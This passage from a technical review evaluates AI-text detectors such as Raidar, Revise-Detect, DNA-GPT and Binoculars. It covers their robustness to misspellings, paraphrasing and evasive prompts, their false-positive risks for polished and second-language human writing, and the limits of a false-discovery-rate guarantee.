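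A rewriter corrects misspellings, and Revise-Detect counts the corrections as signs of a human author. In DNA-GPT, one misspelt word is enough to break a matching phrase. Revise-Detect worked better with synonyms than with misspellings, since a rewriter can leave synonyms alone. This fits the idea that Revise-Detect partly measures how polished a text is.

The translation test was probably harsher than a test with good translations would be. In one of the benchmark's examples, translation introduced the phrase "Weldid numbers" into a human abstract about the "Weyl algebra". A better translation would leave fewer errors for the rewriter to fix. A spelling checker could also correct some of the misspellings before detection, but it would remove real mistakes that help identify human texts.

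With the benchmark's own thresholds, DNA-GPT caught fewer than 2% of the back-translated texts, Revise-Detect caught none and Binoculars caught 40%. Thresholds set on one kind of alteration also worked badly on others. In those tests, Revise-Detect averaged an F1 of 50.6 and DNA-GPT 42.0, both below the 66.7 that comes from flagging every text as AI-written. Binoculars averaged 74.7.

A RoBERTa classifier trained on similarly altered texts had an AUROC above 0.96 in every row of the table. But when it was trained only on unaltered machine text, it had an F1 of 64.3 on texts with misspellings and synonyms, so it too needed altered texts in its training data.

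### Random edits and swapped words

*DNA-GPT* reported a much better result, with AUROC falling only from 0.991 to 0.985 when the T5 model replaced about half of the text. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of test as simulating limited, random human edits.

Several differences could explain why DNA-GPT did so much worse in *DetectRL*. That benchmark ran it without the source model, and its synonym attack chose words vulnerable to replacement instead of random ones. The position of the changes also matters. About half of the four-word phrases survive if T5 replaces half the text in long stretches, but only about one in 16 survives if it replaces each word with a probability of one half. Even one in 16 could be enough for a high AUROC when human texts score almost zero.

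Zhou and colleagues tested two alterations on news, Wikipedia passages and stories. They paraphrased the machine texts with a T5-based model, and separately swapped two neighbouring words in every sentence of more than 20 words. Raidar's AUROC fell substantially, as did ImBD's on the paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Learn-to-Distance had the highest AUROC in all six tests. Its score held steady or rose on news and fell slightly on the other two datasets.

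The word-swapping result is encouraging because swapping words should make machine text look more human to this detector. A swap lowers the text's probability, and the rewriter will probably restore the normal order, which increases the distance between the text and its rewrite. However, neither test involved someone who knew how the detector worked and tried to defeat it.

### Prompts designed to evade Raidar

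Mao and colleagues tested deliberate evasion. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo disguise its text with two prompts, one asking for a human style and the other for text that another GPT model would change heavily. In each cell below, the first F1 score is for a classifier trained only on the ordinary prompt, and the second is for one trained on the two prompts not used in the test.

| Prompt behind the test texts | Code | Yelp reviews | arXiv abstracts |
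|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.4; 92.8 | 87.8; 58.0 | 81.9; 82.3 |
| Human style | 34.2; 87.0 | 61.4; 69.2 | 43.8; 91.9 |
| Aimed at the detector | 25.6; 88.9 | 61.4; 73.2 | 50.9; 93.1 |

Before the extra training, every score on disguised text was below the 66.7 that a detector would get by flagging every text as machine-written. If the human programs and the classifier stayed the same, the code scores imply that the share of machine-written programs Raidar caught fell from more than 90% to about 21% with one prompt and 15% with the other.

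Simply asking for a human style worked about as well as the prompt aimed at the detector, and better on abstracts, so people could evade Raidar without knowing it exists.

Training on varied prompts restored most of the accuracy on code and raised the scores on disguised abstracts above 90, but F1 on ordinary Yelp reviews fell from 87.8 to 58.0. Mao and colleagues suspect that different prompts change short reviews more than other texts, and that the classifier therefore learned from examples unlike those in the test.

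The recovery may also depend on how similar the two evasive prompts are. Both have GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase its text, so training a classifier on one should help it detect the other. The experiment doesn't show how well the training would work against back-translation or misspellings.

The prompts reduced Raidar's performance much more than imitation prompts reduced Revise-Detect's in *DetectRL*, but the tests are not equivalent. Raidar's classifier was fixed before it was tested on the disguised texts, whereas Revise-Detect was measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold.

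### Why careful writing can look machine-made

If revision-based detectors partly measure how polished a text is, they may flag the work of a professional writer who leaves little to correct, or of a student who has used a model to fix the grammar.

Suppose a student writes "The results was clear and we repeats the test twice". A grammar correction changes "was" to "were" and "repeats" to "repeated". The two versions share five of their nine pairs of neighbouring words, so GECScore measures a similarity of 0.56. If the student makes those corrections before submitting the sentence, GECScore's rewriter has nothing to change and the similarity is 1.0. This is the most machine-like score possible, even though the student thought of the sentence and wrote eight of its ten words.

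*DetectRL* contains a test of this problem, in which Wu and colleagues altered the human texts and still counted them as human:

| Change to the human text | DNA-GPT | Revise-Detect | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.880 | 0.869 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrased | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.800 |
| Misspellings and synonyms | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Mixed with machine-written sentences | 0.874 | 0.855 | 0.938 |

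Paraphrasing hurt Revise-Detect the most. Its AUROC fell to 0.654, meaning the paraphrased human text looked more machine-like than the machine text in 35% of pairs, up from 13% before paraphrasing. But misspellings and synonyms made human texts very easy to recognise.

The figure for paraphrasing may understate the danger of polishing, because it combines results for DIPPER, polishing by a language model and back-translation. Poor back-translation adds errors, which should make human text look more human. If Revise-Detect scored as highly on back-translated human texts as on misspelt ones, its average for DIPPER and polishing would be about 0.49, no better than guessing.

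### Human text revised by a model

Most benchmarks count revised human text as machine-written, so a detector scores well by flagging people who used a model to improve their own work. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on three newer models, Raidar averaged an AUROC of 0.886 on polished human texts and Revise-Detect averaged 0.636. Raidar therefore ranked a polished human text as more machine-like than an untouched one in almost nine out of ten pairs. The polishing followed a randomly chosen style, so it probably changed more than a grammar check would.

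Zhang and colleagues created MixSet, a collection of 3,600 texts of 50 to 250 words that combine human and machine work. Some are human texts that GPT-4 or Llama 2 polished, rewrote or completed. Others are machine texts that were edited by people or given human-like errors. Existing detectors struggled with these texts, particularly when the changes were subtle. None of the 12 detectors in the study continues or rewrites passages, so this finding does not apply directly to DNA-GPT or Raidar.

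A July 2026 benchmark compares revised human text with revised machine text. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) began with 1,800 human texts, split equally among news, stories and web pages. For each one, four open models wrote a new text on the same topic and rewrote both the human original and their own text. The table shows the share of texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

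| Detector | Written by a model | Human text rewritten by a model | Machine text rewritten by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 83.0% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 12.2% | 64.6% |

These detectors missed most human texts that a model had rewritten, but still caught most machine texts that the same model had rewritten. They are therefore less likely to flag someone who uses a model to rewrite their own essay than someone who asks it to write the essay. But the risk for someone who has their essay rewritten is still much higher than the 1% for people who used no model.

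ARB measured how much the models changed each text, though it did not test any detectors that continue or rewrite text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average edit distance was 0.60 for human originals and 0.35 for machine originals. For texts from four different models, this supports the premise of revision-based detection that models change human writing more than machine writing.

However, the comparison favours that premise in two ways. Each model rewrote its own text, whereas a detector often has to use a different model. The human originals were also longer, averaging 297 words compared with 237 for the models' texts, and the models shortened them more. Perrone and Romano acknowledge that the difference in detection rates may come partly from the amount of rewriting, not only from who wrote the original.

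They also did not measure what happens when a model revises a human text that a model has already rewritten, as a revision-based detector would do with such a text. If the first rewrite moved the text close to what a model would write, the second should change little, and the detector would give it a machine-like score.

In *DETECTRL-X*, GECScore and Revise-Detect were better than Binoculars when the task included identifying revised human text. Identifying such text can be useful. In *HLPD*, Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025) argue that even minor AI revisions can introduce subtle errors into legal or medical writing, where the author should understand every word.

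Dai and colleagues ran DNA-GPT on revised text, but they group it with detectors that use token probabilities, so they may not have tested its text-only score.

### People writing in a second language

Perrone and Romano cite *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) as evidence that false positives can fall unfairly on people writing in a second language. The risk may differ for text-only methods, but *DetectRL*, ARB, and the main experiments on Raidar and Learn-to-Distance don't report results by the writer's first language.

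The way these methods work suggests that a limited vocabulary could raise the risk of a false alarm from DNA-GPT, because the writer may rely on common phrases that a model is more likely to reproduce when it continues the text. Grammatical mistakes would lower the risk from a revision-based detector, because the rewriter would correct them. The near-perfect results on misspelt human texts in *DetectRL* are consistent with this, though software added those mistakes and second-language writers may make different ones.

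That protection disappears if the writer corrects the mistakes first. Zhang and colleagues note that many non-native speakers use language models to polish their drafts and avoid grammar problems. This would remove the errors that lead GECScore to classify their work as human.

A direct test would be to run the detectors on second-language writers' essays before and after grammar correction, using the same threshold for both, and report the share of these human-written essays flagged as AI.

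### A guarantee about the other error

A method from June 2026 gives rewrite-based detectors a statistical guarantee. It adapts knockoff filtering, which controls errors by comparing real data with artificial counterparts. The method uses each text's rewrite as its artificial counterpart.

Liu gives each text a signed score, sᵢ, by comparing it with its rewrite. Human texts should mostly have positive scores, while scores for machine texts should be symmetric around zero. The number of machine texts far below zero then indicates how many lie equally far above it. The method uses the smallest positive threshold c that satisfies:

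(#{sᵢ ≤ −c} + 1) / max(#{sᵢ ≥ c}, 1) ≤ q

where # means "the number of texts" and q is the error limit that the user chooses. The method accepts texts above the threshold as human.

Suppose three texts score −0.5 or lower and 40 score 0.5 or higher. By symmetry, about three of those 40 are probably machine-written. Adding one as a safety margin gives 4/40, or 10%, so a threshold of 0.5 meets a 10% limit.

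In statistical terms, the null hypothesis is that a text is machine-written, and a "discovery" is a text accepted as human. The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of machine texts among those accepted:

FDR = E[ machine texts accepted / all texts accepted ] ≤ q

The guarantee therefore limits how much machine writing passes as human. Liu mentions false accusations as a reason for the work, but the guarantee does not limit how many human texts the method fails to accept as human. If a school treated every other text as machine-written, it could accuse any number of honest students and the guarantee would still hold.

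If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and the limit is that at most 20% of accepted essays may be machine-written, accepting all 1,000 would meet the limit, because only 10% are machine-written. Accepting just ten human essays would also meet it, but would leave the other 890 human essays unaccepted.

The method could limit false accusations in the same way only if its null hypothesis were that a person wrote the text, and if human texts had symmetric scores. But it relies on rewriting to move human texts consistently towards the model's style, which makes their scores asymmetric.

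Even the existing guarantee holds only approximately in practice. Liu tested it on equal numbers of human and machine texts, with a limit of 20%. Machine texts made up 16% to 17% of those that Learn-to-Distance accepted, but about 22% of those that ImBD accepted when the machine text came from the two GPT models. Liu acknowledges that the guarantee is not exact when the symmetry is imperfect.

The method also does not work directly with every rewrite-based detector, although Liu describes it as suitable for any of them. It needs scores that can be negative, and the three detectors Liu tested all use token probabilities. Raidar's edit distance is never negative, so the count of texts below −c would always be zero, and the method would accept nearly everything in a large batch.

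### What a 1% error rate means for 1,000 essays

A school can limit false accusations more directly by setting the detector's threshold to flag 1% of known human essays. Suppose it then checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector catches 30% of the machine-written ones, which is close to the rate implied by GECScore's strict result in *DETECTRL-X*.

| Author | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
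|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Human | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Nine of the 39 flagged essays are human work, so 23% of the flags are wrong, even though the false positive rate is 1%. The detector also misses 70 of the 100 machine-written essays.

The 1% rate applies only to writers like those whose essays the school used to set the threshold. Suppose 200 of the 900 honest students had a model correct their grammar, which the school allows, and the detector flags 10% of them. It would flag 20 of these students and seven of the other 700, so 27 of the 57 flags, or 47%, would be wrong. If disguising the text also cut the detection rate to 10%, only ten machine-written essays would be flagged, and 27 of the 37 flagged students would have written their own essays.
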